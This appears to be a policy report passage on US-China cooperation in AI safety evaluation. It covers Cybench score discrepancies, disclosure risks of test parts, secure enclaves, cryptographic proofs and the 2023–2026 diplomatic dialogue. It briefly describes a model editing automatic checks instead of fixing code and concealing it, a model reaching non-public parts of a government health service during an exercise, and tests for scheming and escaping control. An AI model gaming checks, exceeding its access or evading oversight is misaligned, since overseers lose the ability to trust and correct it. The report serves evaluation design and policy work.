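Elicitation is a more likely cause of the gap. The laboratory stopped each run after 30 messages, and R1-0528 was among the models that ran out of messages on some harder puzzles. CAISI appears to limit agents by tokens instead, though for ExploitBench in 2026 it allowed 300 messages per task. The laboratory also let the agent submit three answers, which should have raised its score only slightly, since 83 of the 90 successes across all the models came on the first answer. Internet access doesn't seem to explain the gap. CAISI later searched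 its test logs for agents that had looked up Cybench solutions online and found no cases involving R1-0528.

A change in elicitation can easily produce a gap of this size. In the laboratory's own results, turning on reasoning mode raised the Cybench score of Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b from 5 percent to 17.5 percent, a larger difference than the one between the two teams.

But the message limit can't be the whole explanation, because the two teams' scores also differ on tests that involve no messages or tools. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, the laboratory's score for R1-0528 was 83.6 percent and CAISI's was 89. On GPQA the scores were 69.7 and 81.3. The laboratory took some of its general scores from an existing leaderboard instead of running the tests itself, which may explain some of the difference. The laboratory also lists the same GPQA score for V3-0324, a DeepSeek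 model without the reasoning step, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

How each team ran the model may also have affected the results. Shanghai AI Laboratory sent its questions to a vendor's service, while CAISI ran the weights itself (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). A vendor can add filters or change settings without telling the tester. CAISI warns in its GLM-5.2 report that tests through such services may give different results, especially for safeguards.

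The difference therefore comes mainly from the method, although the published scores don't show how much each part of the method contributed. Either team could find out by rerunning R1-0528 under the other's settings, since the weights are public. For example, the laboratory could remove its message limit, or CAISI could impose one. It would also help if each team first reproduced a score the developer published. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 to check its setup, and also found that the model's maths scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. A similar check on R1-0528 would probably have exposed the GPQA discrepancy.

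The gap seems even larger for GPT-5, an American model. CAISI's Cybench figure for it was 73.5 percent. Concordia AI's 2025 report also covered GPT-5, but the highest Cybench score in the report was 40 percent, so GPT-5 scored at most 40 if Concordia ran it on that benchmark. Cheating explains very little of the difference. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, found that agents had solved a Cybench puzzle by looking up the answer in only 0.3 percent of the logs. They recommended that evaluators standardise what agents may use on each benchmark to make results comparable.

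These differences affect conclusions about safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory relied partly on the models' Cybench scores when it found that none had crossed the yellow line for hacking. If the message limit held those scores down, the models were more dangerous than they appeared, and the laboratory may have put some of them in the wrong zone.

The choice of comparison models also matters. R1-0528 had the highest Cybench score of the laboratory's 18 models, including the American ones. In CAISI's results, it was far behind GPT-5 and also behind Opus 4, which scored 46.9. The laboratory had tested smaller or cheaper American models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and it stopped adding models on July 10, 2025, before GPT-5 came out. A reader of the laboratory's report would conclude that China had caught up in hacking ability, while a reader of CAISI's would conclude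 that it was well behind, even though the two teams' scores for R1-0528 were only about four puzzles apart.

### What each country tests for

American and Chinese tests match most closely on hacking, because testers in both countries publish scores on the same puzzles. The biology tests overlap less. CAISI's test for GLM-5.2 measured only whether the model would answer, while the two Chinese organizations also tested what models know and whether they can correct faulty laboratory procedures.

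The Chinese organizations have published more than CAISI on loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for scheming and self-replication. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four of the models Concordia tested scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty, and 30 percent scored below 50. CAISI's five assessments of Chinese models contain no comparable test. They cover hacking and safeguards, but also cost, popularity and censorship, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

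China's official testing started with content. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested what models said about subjects such as public morality before it added risks from the most advanced models. The older concerns remain strong in government work. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities were building a new safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Such a benchmark would help a bank choose a chatbot, but it wouldn't measure whether a model could help someone culture a pathogen.

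CAISI also tests political content, but with the opposite aim. It measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and treats a high score as a fault. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English. A Chinese regulator would probably see the same answers as compliance with the law. The two governments could not agree on a pass mark for such a test, so a joint evaluation would have to leave it out.

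Chinese researchers are paying more attention to weapons and loss of control. In 2025, Concordia launched a monitoring platform that it describes as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds another set of tests for risks from the most advanced models. Most of the team works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

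Developers are also starting to take part. In November 2026, staff from Concordia and Z.ai published a joint plan for managing the risks of open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). In July, CAISI had noted that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards. Whether Z.ai publishes such results for its next model will be a good test of how seriously it takes the plan.

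### Whether national tests serve competition

Critics say CAISI's evaluations are a weapon in a trade contest. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the DeepSeek report a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this view some support when CAISI published the report, describing it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

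Other Americans have since used the results to argue against Chinese products. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) valued CAISI's work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". In August, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for limits on Chinese models. It cited CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

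Some Chinese commentators read American warnings in the same way. A Chinese journal's editors told readers that the alleged security threats were ultimately a means of lobbying the American state to suppress China. Their comment appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The editors were not writing about CAISI, but the report recommends that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. Chinese readers who accept the editors' view are unlikely to see CAISI as a neutral laboratory.

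In reply, CAISI's defenders can point out that it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not select them to suit the results. It also publishes findings that favour Chinese companies. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. The DeepSeek report came with disclaimers about the limits of its method, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. In the R1-0528 comparison, CAISI gave the Chinese model higher marks for general knowledge and science than a Chinese state-backed laboratory did, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make it look bad.

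Choosing benchmarks in advance prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't explain why a safety assessment should include a model's popularity or price. When CAISI compared safeguards, it also tested the American models with the filters their developers add to the public service, but GLM-5.2 without any, as a user who downloads it would run it. That is a fair picture of what each user gets, but it partly measures the difference between a closed service and an open-weight model rather than the care each company took in training.

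Chinese testers can rerun the public benchmarks, but not PortBench or CAISI's private tests of hijacking and safeguards. Keeping these tests secret protects them, but also prevents Chinese testers from reproducing some of the results least favourable to Chinese models.

Even a result that both sides reproduced might not satisfy Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A lawmaker who believes this will accept a bad result as proof of danger but conclude from a good one that the test missed something.

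## What each side would have to disclose, and how to disclose less

If CAISI shared its private hijacking tests so that Chinese testers could check its results, Chinese developers could train their next models on those tests. A partner has to see enough of any evaluation to trust the result, but what it sees could help someone make a weapon, help a developer build a better model, or show where the other country's models are weak. Weapons knowledge does the most harm if it reaches a terrorist. A rival government already has its own weapons scientists, so it would usually gain more from learning about the other country's models than from learning about weapons.

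### What each part gives away

A *threat scenario* gives away little in outline, for example that a government worries about a beginner with a home laboratory. But testers need a version that names the weapon and the steps where a beginner would get stuck, which amounts to expert advice on which attacks are practical. A scenario for a cyberattack can also expose a country's own weak points. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that modeling the risk to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of it. Partners can share the outline (who the attacker is, what resources they have, how many people they could harm) and withhold the rest.

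The *tasks* can be dangerous even without the answers, because a well-chosen question shows which step matters. A beginner who reads a question about why a loaf collapsed after a long night in a warm kitchen learns to watch the time and temperature. Two hundred such questions about a pathogen would come close to showing a beginner what to study. A developer could also score a model on the tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that a numerical measure of progress would help someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability.

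The answer key is the most hazardous part of a test of a model's weapons knowledge, because experts have verified the answers. It is also the easiest part to withhold, because the side that wrote the questions can do the grading itself. In a hacking puzzle, by contrast, the answer is just a secret string that is useless outside the puzzle.

A rival developer would learn most from the *elicitation method*, the techniques testers use to bring out a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues use the prompt "think step by step" to show how a testing technique can become a product improvement. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when given this instruction, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models. A criminal could use the same techniques to get better results from a model. Partners could withhold the prompts and training data that bring out a dangerous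 ability and still share settings that help explain the results, such as the 30-message limit that probably lowered R1-0528's hacking score in Shanghai. Sharing these settings would reveal much less than sharing the prompts and training data.

*Scores* show a rival how capable a model is and show a criminal which model to use. Scores by topic reveal more to both than a total does. There is almost nothing to protect in an open-weight model's scores, because anyone can test the model. An unreleased model's score may be a state secret, and people can give it away without quoting it. Guest and Williams (2024) observe in *Topics for track IIs* that listeners who learn a developer has started testing for a particular danger may infer that its models could plausibly pose that danger.

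Finally, a record of how testers got past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the fault. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies people already have. Testers can limit the damage by telling the developer first and publishing the success rate without the prompts.

### What rivals can share, according to two papers

Bucknall and colleagues assess cooperation between rivals by four risks. Shared work might advance the most capable models everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose secrets about other technologies, such as weapons or power grids. It might also give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use. Bucknall and colleagues rate four kinds of work against these risks. *Verification* confirms claims about an AI system, such as how much computing a developer used to train it. *Protocols*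 are written procedures and best practices, *infrastructure* is shared hardware and software, and *evaluations* are methods for testing models.

| | Advances all models | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
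| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the best areas for cooperation between rivals, but they don't advise against the other two. In their judgement, no risk is above moderate. The paper leaves out the benefits of each kind of work. All of them listed affiliations in Western countries, and a Chinese official might worry more than they do about, for example, foreign inspectors in a data centre.

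A joint evaluation also falls under more than one row of the table. An agreement on how to set a threshold or report a result is a protocol, which carries minimal risk throughout. The software that runs the tests is infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing programs such as Britain's Inspect probably don't expose secrets. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses Inspect. The moderate rating for evaluations comes from tests of weapons and hacking, which need specialist knowledge. Two governments therefore learn little from the overall rating for evaluations and need to check what each test contains.

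Guest and Williams, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offer a way to sort the tests by looking for topics that Americans and Chinese could discuss unofficially without either of two harms. One is *proliferation*, the spread of information on how to build AI systems that are better at attacking people or at tasks with military uses. The other is *unintended capabilities disclosure*, revealing how good a country's systems are when its government would rather keep that secret. A participant might do this by accident, or deliberately in the hope of building trust.

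By these criteria, rivals should prefer to discuss tests of *evasive* capabilities, which would help a model escape human control, over tests of *offensive* ones, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Testers often have to strengthen an ability to measure it, a step called elicitation, so explaining the test partly explains how to strengthen the ability. A rival could use a better weapons adviser against the country that helped improve it, but it is harder to see how it would use a model that disobeys everyone, including its owners. Guest and Williams add that a government may prefer its rival to be unsure how good the rival's own offensive systems are, because that makes it harder for the rival to plan how to use them.

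Guest and Williams state several limits to this argument. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another server also measures how well the model works alone, which interests anyone who builds agents. Helping a rival test for offensive abilities might even be in a country's interest if the rival seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to attack. They also leave open how much safety a country should give up to avoid leaks. That matters because they expect that few developers would knowingly release a dangerous model, but a developer without good tests may not know that its model is dangerous.

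The two papers broadly agree, but they are not independent. Bucknall and colleagues cite the earlier paper, and one of their two lead authors, Saad Siddiqui, had advised Guest and Williams on it. The papers' agreement is better evidence of what a small group of Western specialists thinks than of what either government would accept.

### A weapons test and a cheating test

A test of whether a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon is a poor candidate for joint evaluation by both papers' criteria. Its questions and answers contain the kind of specialist knowledge that concerns Bucknall and colleagues, and the ability it measures is offensive in Guest and Williams' sense. A joint test would also expose more people to this material, and a leak cannot be undone.

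The two sides could still discuss how to design such a test, including how many beginners a study needs, what the group without the model may use, how to vet the experts who write the questions, and where to set the threshold. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift is already public, so American testers could discuss much of this without disclosing anything new. They would have to be careful when drawing on their own testing experience, though. A tester who says that multiple-choice questions are no longer useful because models now get them all right reveals how good American models are.

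Both teams could also practise on a harmless task, such as growing baker's yeast in a school laboratory. Each team would recruit beginners, give half of them a model, and measure how much the model helped. This would show whether the teams' methods agree without anyone touching a pathogen, but not how much a model knows about pathogens or whether it refuses to discuss them. Each government would still have to run those dangerous tests alone.

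A test of whether models cheat is much easier to share, because nothing in it would help anyone make a weapon. For example, testers could give a model a faulty program and a set of automatic checks, and ask it to make the program pass. The model cheats if it edits the checks instead of fixing the program. The testers record how often this happens and whether the model admits it afterwards.

Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals can test some subjects without revealing secrets, such as a model's tendency to produce false content, and cheating seems similar. Guest and Williams don't discuss cheating, which is a tendency and not a capability, but their reasoning probably favours this test too, because a model that conceals its shortcuts is evading oversight in a small way. Both countries also have an ordinary interest in the subject. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and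 Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found that unreliable AI systems worried people in both countries.

The cheating test carries some risk. A model that repairs programs instead of faking the repair is a better product, so a developer that learns from the test may gain customers as well as make its model safer. A rival would also learn when the other country's models deceive their users. Choosing a task that would take a skilled programmer a week suggests that the testers have a model that can attempt it. A developer that trains on the tasks may also produce a model that cheats only in situations the test doesn't cover.

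Partners can deal with that last problem by publishing some of the tasks only after the test is over. They can't do this with a biological-weapons test, because its questions would be just as dangerous afterwards. Any arrangement for sharing those questions would have to keep them secret indefinitely, even if governments changed or relations collapsed.

### Who may use which models

Testers also need access to the model itself. Giving them access to an open-weight model reveals nothing new, because its weights are already public. But the most capable American models are closed, so a joint test restricted to open-weight models would miss them.

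American companies restrict closed models in different ways. OpenAI does not include China or Hong Kong in the list of places where it supports API access, and it warns that it may block or suspend accounts used from unlisted places. It does serve some Chinese-owned companies abroad. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed in July that they supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

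InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) reports how the two companies explained Chinese-owned firms' access to their models. OpenAI said it allowed these firms to use its products in places where it could monitor them for attempts to copy its models by distillation. A month earlier, it had cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the American authorities. Google said its products were available in Hong Kong and Singapore on terms that forbid distillation. It conceded that restrictions based only on location were easy to get round.

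Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. Since September 2025 it has barred any organisation controlled by an unsupported country such as China, wherever it operates, including companies more than 50 percent Chinese-owned. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and Chinese firms could distil Anthropic's models. The announcement mentions no exception for safety research.

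In July 2026, Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect companies reaching Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, after reports that Ant Group, ByteDance and others had done so (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). An updated policy took effect on November 12, and Anthropic may now ask users for a government identity document and a selfie (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*). Some users said they had lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs.

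Eight days later, OpenAI tightened a different rule: any service that gives other people direct access to its models now needs its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. An app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need approval under this rule.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI both tested Claude models in 2025. Anthropic's published terms bar both from opening an account in mainland China to repeat those tests on its current models. Even a paid account would come with the public service's filters, so a Chinese tester would need access with relaxed safeguards to measure capability, as OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other.

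The companies have commercial reasons to refuse. By late November, their blocks on distillation and new American limits on the use of overseas data centres were delaying leading Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A company will be reluctant to make exceptions to blocks that are holding back its competitors. The data-centre limits could also leave joint testers with fewer new open-weight models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which normally leaves six months between major releases, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

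### Sealed computers

Testers can evaluate a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions by running the test in a *secure enclave*. This is a protected area, available on some processors, whose contents stay encrypted even to the machine's owner. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the testers send in their encrypted questions and a grading program. The enclave runs the test and releases the score, with a signed record of the software and files it used.

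Both sides have to inspect the program before it runs. A dishonest tester could write one that hides parts of the model in the decimal places of the scores, so the partners should fix the form of the output in advance, perhaps as a single whole number. Both sides also have to trust the processor. If an American company made it, Chinese testers would be relying on that company's signature. If the machine is in either country, the host has physical access to it, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that hardware for checking compliance would probably have to withstand tampering. They suggest publishing the code of any jointly developed verification system and paying people to find its flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

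Secrecy also makes the test worse. Eliciting a model's abilities well usually means reading what it did, changing the prompt and trying again, which testers can't do if they see only a number. People can't grade the answers either, and the International Network found AI graders unreliable. A sealed test therefore works much better for multiple-choice questions and hacking puzzles, which a simple program can grade, than for open-ended advice about biology.

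The technology was still at an early stage in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues describe "early proofs-of-concept" for environments that keep test data private, and cite a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. This work is still some way from testing a leading closed model between governments that expect each other to cheat.

### Cryptographic proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* can reduce the need to trust hardware. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. An American developer could use one to prove that certain answers came from its model while keeping the model secret.

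The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model, *c* = *H*(*w*, *r*), where *w* is the model's weights, *r* is a secret random number, and *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can work back from *c* to the weights, and the developer can't in practice find different weights that give the same *c*. The testers then send a question *x*. The developer returns an answer *y* with a proof that there are weights *w* and a number *r* such that *H*(*w*, *r*) = *c* and the model with those weights answers *x* with *y*. The testers can check the proof without learning *w*. Because a model's answers are partly random, the two sides must also agree on how to generate the random numbers it uses. Otherwise the developer could run the model many times and submit the answer it liked best.

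The protection works in only one direction, because the developer has to run the questions and therefore sees them. This is acceptable for a cheating test that the partners intend to publish, but it would give a foreign company the contents of a weapons test. The proof shows that a model gave an answer, but not that the test was good or that the model is safe. The answer may come from a poor prompt or a badly chosen question. Proofs of safety belong to a separate field, formal verification, whose methods Bucknall and colleagues consider inadequate for language models.

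Researchers had proposed proofs of this kind for neural networks by 2022 and for evaluations by 2024, in work that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Proving a short answer from a small model is manageable, but a single attempt at a puzzle in the International Network's hacking test could use 2.5 million tokens, and a suspicious partner would want proof of all of them. The network's members used neither enclaves nor such proofs for their published comparisons, as far as their report shows.

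### A neutral host

A third country could run the test for both sides. The developers would give it access to their models, the two governments would supply tasks, and its testers would write a report that both had agreed to accept. This is the most familiar in practice of the methods that protect a closed model. Singapore has played a similar role in the International Network, although the members were on good terms and the tests contained no weapons secrets.

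The companies' rules affect who could do the work. Anthropic's ownership rule would still cover a Chinese laboratory that opened an office in Singapore, but not Singapore's own government testers. A host that let Chinese researchers send their own prompts to an OpenAI model might count as a service that provides direct access and need OpenAI's approval. If the host ran the prompts itself and passed on only the results, it would have a better case that the rule didn't apply, but it would be sensible to ask OpenAI first.

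Both governments would have to believe that the host is competent, that neither of them has pressured it, and that the other's spies are not reading its files. No report from the host can prove any of this. A weapons test would also spread dangerous knowledge to a third country, which neither government wants. Sealed computers would help because the questions could stay encrypted and neither rival could easily tamper with a machine on neutral ground.

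### Exchanging scores alone

Each side would disclose the least by running its own secret test and telling the other the result, without sharing questions, prompts or weights. They could do this now, and both countries' testers already publish scores. However, a score alone doesn't prove that anyone ran a test, and R1-0528's two different Cybench scores show how hard it is to interpret even an honest score.

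The two sides could reveal even less by saying only whether a model passed an agreed threshold. They would have to limit how many thresholds each side can ask about, because a side that can keep asking can halve the range each time. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a whole-number score between 0 and 100.

Partners can make scores from private tests more informative by first running both tests on the same open-weight models. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have a private biology test and run it on the same five models. If the tests had nothing in common, the two rankings would match only about once in 120 tries. Matching rankings would therefore suggest that the tests measure something similar, and neither laboratory would have to show the other any questions.

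That similarity might only reflect general ability, since a model that is good at biology is usually good at mathematics too. The five models should include at least two that are equally capable overall but know different amounts of biology, for example because one developer removed biology papers from the training data. If both tests score those two models differently, the tests are probably measuring biology.

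Each laboratory could also publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of its question file before the test. If a dispute arose later, an inspector trusted by both sides could compare the file with the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results, though this wouldn't show that the questions were good.

### Whether the tested model is the real one

A developer that wanted a good result could hand over an older model, or a copy trained to fail questions about weapons. A sealed computer would run either one correctly, and a cryptographic proof would certify its answers, so neither safeguard would reveal the substitution. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because anyone can compare the fingerprints of the tested files with those of the published ones.

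For a closed model, testers can ask the copy they received and the public service the same harmless questions and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution but miss a copy that differs only on dangerous subjects. It might also raise false alarms, because developers update their public services and add filters to them.

A neutral host could also open an account as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer that it plans to run tests. It would get the same model as the public, but the filters would hide some of what the model can do. Special access removes the filters but lets the developer choose what to supply. The host would do best to use both and compare the results on tasks that the filters allow, such as the cheating test. Testers in mainland China could not make this comparison themselves for Claude or OpenAI's models without breaking the companies' terms,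 so they would have to rely on the host or on their American partners.

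## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

A neutral host or a sealed computer would help little unless both governments consented to the test. They have talked about AI on and off since 2023 but, as far as is publicly known, have not agreed to test a model together. The closest they have come is one sentence in a November 2026 speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said he expected the two sides to exchange testing practices.

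### The first dialogue, 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, and their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* said there was a chance of lasting progress if the governments concentrated on a few concrete issues. It warned that they might otherwise create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

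The first meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* described the planned meeting as an initial exchange of views on AI risks and ways to set shared standards. Neither side announced shared tests, which such standards could have led to. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the talks "constructive".

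The two delegations were mismatched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several other Chinese agencies, including the industry ministry, took part in a supporting role. That ministry is the parent of the testing organization CAICT, so China could have brought testers into the talks.

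Geopolitechs also finds that American officials treated the dialogue as a specialised channel for managing security risks, while China saw it more as one part of a wider effort to steady relations, as climate talks had once been. A government that mainly wants steadier relations can count a cordial meeting as a success even if nobody discusses how to score safety evaluations.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Aesop Academy (2026) describes the agreement as non-binding. Some later accounts overstate its scope. The website AI Prompt Packs, for example, says the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, which would also rule out AI that helps officers read radar data but does not make launch decisions. Either version is a promise about who makes a decision, and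 neither country could check the other's compliance by testing a model.

### Trade negotiators take over

The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the summit, Aesop Academy reported that the planned dialogue would cover unpredictable model behavior, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source models by non-state groups. Safety evaluations measure two of these, unpredictable behavior and misuse. The public announcement after the summit was less specific. On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, and spoke generally of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

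The people in charge had changed since Geneva. Bessent was reportedly leading for the United States, and China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had joined the preliminary discussions. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade negotiating teams had taken over coordination because they already met often and had a stable channel, and their role would probably make the AI talks lean toward trade matters such as export controls.

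Trade officials can arrange a meeting quickly, but neither the Treasury nor China's finance ministry tests AI models. If the dialogue is to cover how to elicit a model's abilities or check an AI grader, each delegation will need someone who has done this work.

Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that the two countries were preparing to hold the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. On September 20, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on economic and trade issues. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and closing sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The planned AI talks had probably become part of the trade talks, although the two delegations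 may have held a separate session on AI that day.

Trump lowered expectations before he met Xi at the White House on September 24. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg, he said super intelligence (SI), his preferred term for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He also said China's position was the same. Xi sounded more eager to cooperate, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that he proposed the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also said AI must stay under human control. Chinese laboratories already test for misuse and loss of control, which are both catastrophic risks, but Xi did not mention testing.

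### The two texts of September 2026

The White House published its account of what the two governments had agreed in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. China's State Council published its own account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
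|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents |
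| Testing of models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Except in what they call the technology, the passages are so alike that the two sides almost certainly negotiated the wording together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general. But it could matter if an ordinary chatbot caused an accident and an American official argued that it was not an "SI incident".

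Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted an earlier conversation, presumably the one in New York, as the first. If so, a discussion on the margins of a trade meeting can count as a round of the dialogue.

An exchange of views on risks could include how each side measures them. Neither passage would prevent CAISI's testers from discussing this with their Chinese counterparts, or require them to. Chinese scholars had more specific ideas. One at Tsinghua University, quoted in AI Safety in China, thought a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrower work instead: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. Of these, the September texts mention only communication about incidents.

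CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw value in its new working groups. Trump's commitment is open to doubt, because he has said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI since it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His remark doesn't rule out an exchange of testing methods, which wouldn't govern anything, but an official proposing one could not count on his enthusiasm.

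### The incident channel

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on it in the talks before the September summit. He later described it as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert.

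The missing details would matter in a case like one from June 2026, when a model in an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, the American government would have had to decide whether an intrusion that exposed no personal records was serious, whether to warn Beijing at once or wait for OpenAI to investigate, and how to convince Beijing that no American agency had ordered the intrusion. The September texts don't help with any of these decisions.

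In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to warn each other about an incident, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A joint hacking test would need a channel like this in case an agent escaped. The channel might also lead the governments to discuss evaluation. To agree on which incidents are serious, they would need some shared idea of which model abilities are dangerous, which is close to agreeing on a threshold for concern. But the two countries could also use the channel for years to warn each other after accidents without learning anything about each other's tests.

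### Bessent's statement on testing

Bessent went further on November 10 in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the United States expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried Reuters' report.

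Bessent was stating an American expectation, which China has not publicly confirmed. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing before release or human control of important decisions. The omission is weak evidence of reluctance, because the summary dates from September and the American fact sheet of the same week did not list testing either. China may have agreed to the subject in private, or Bessent may have been announcing what he hoped to discuss.

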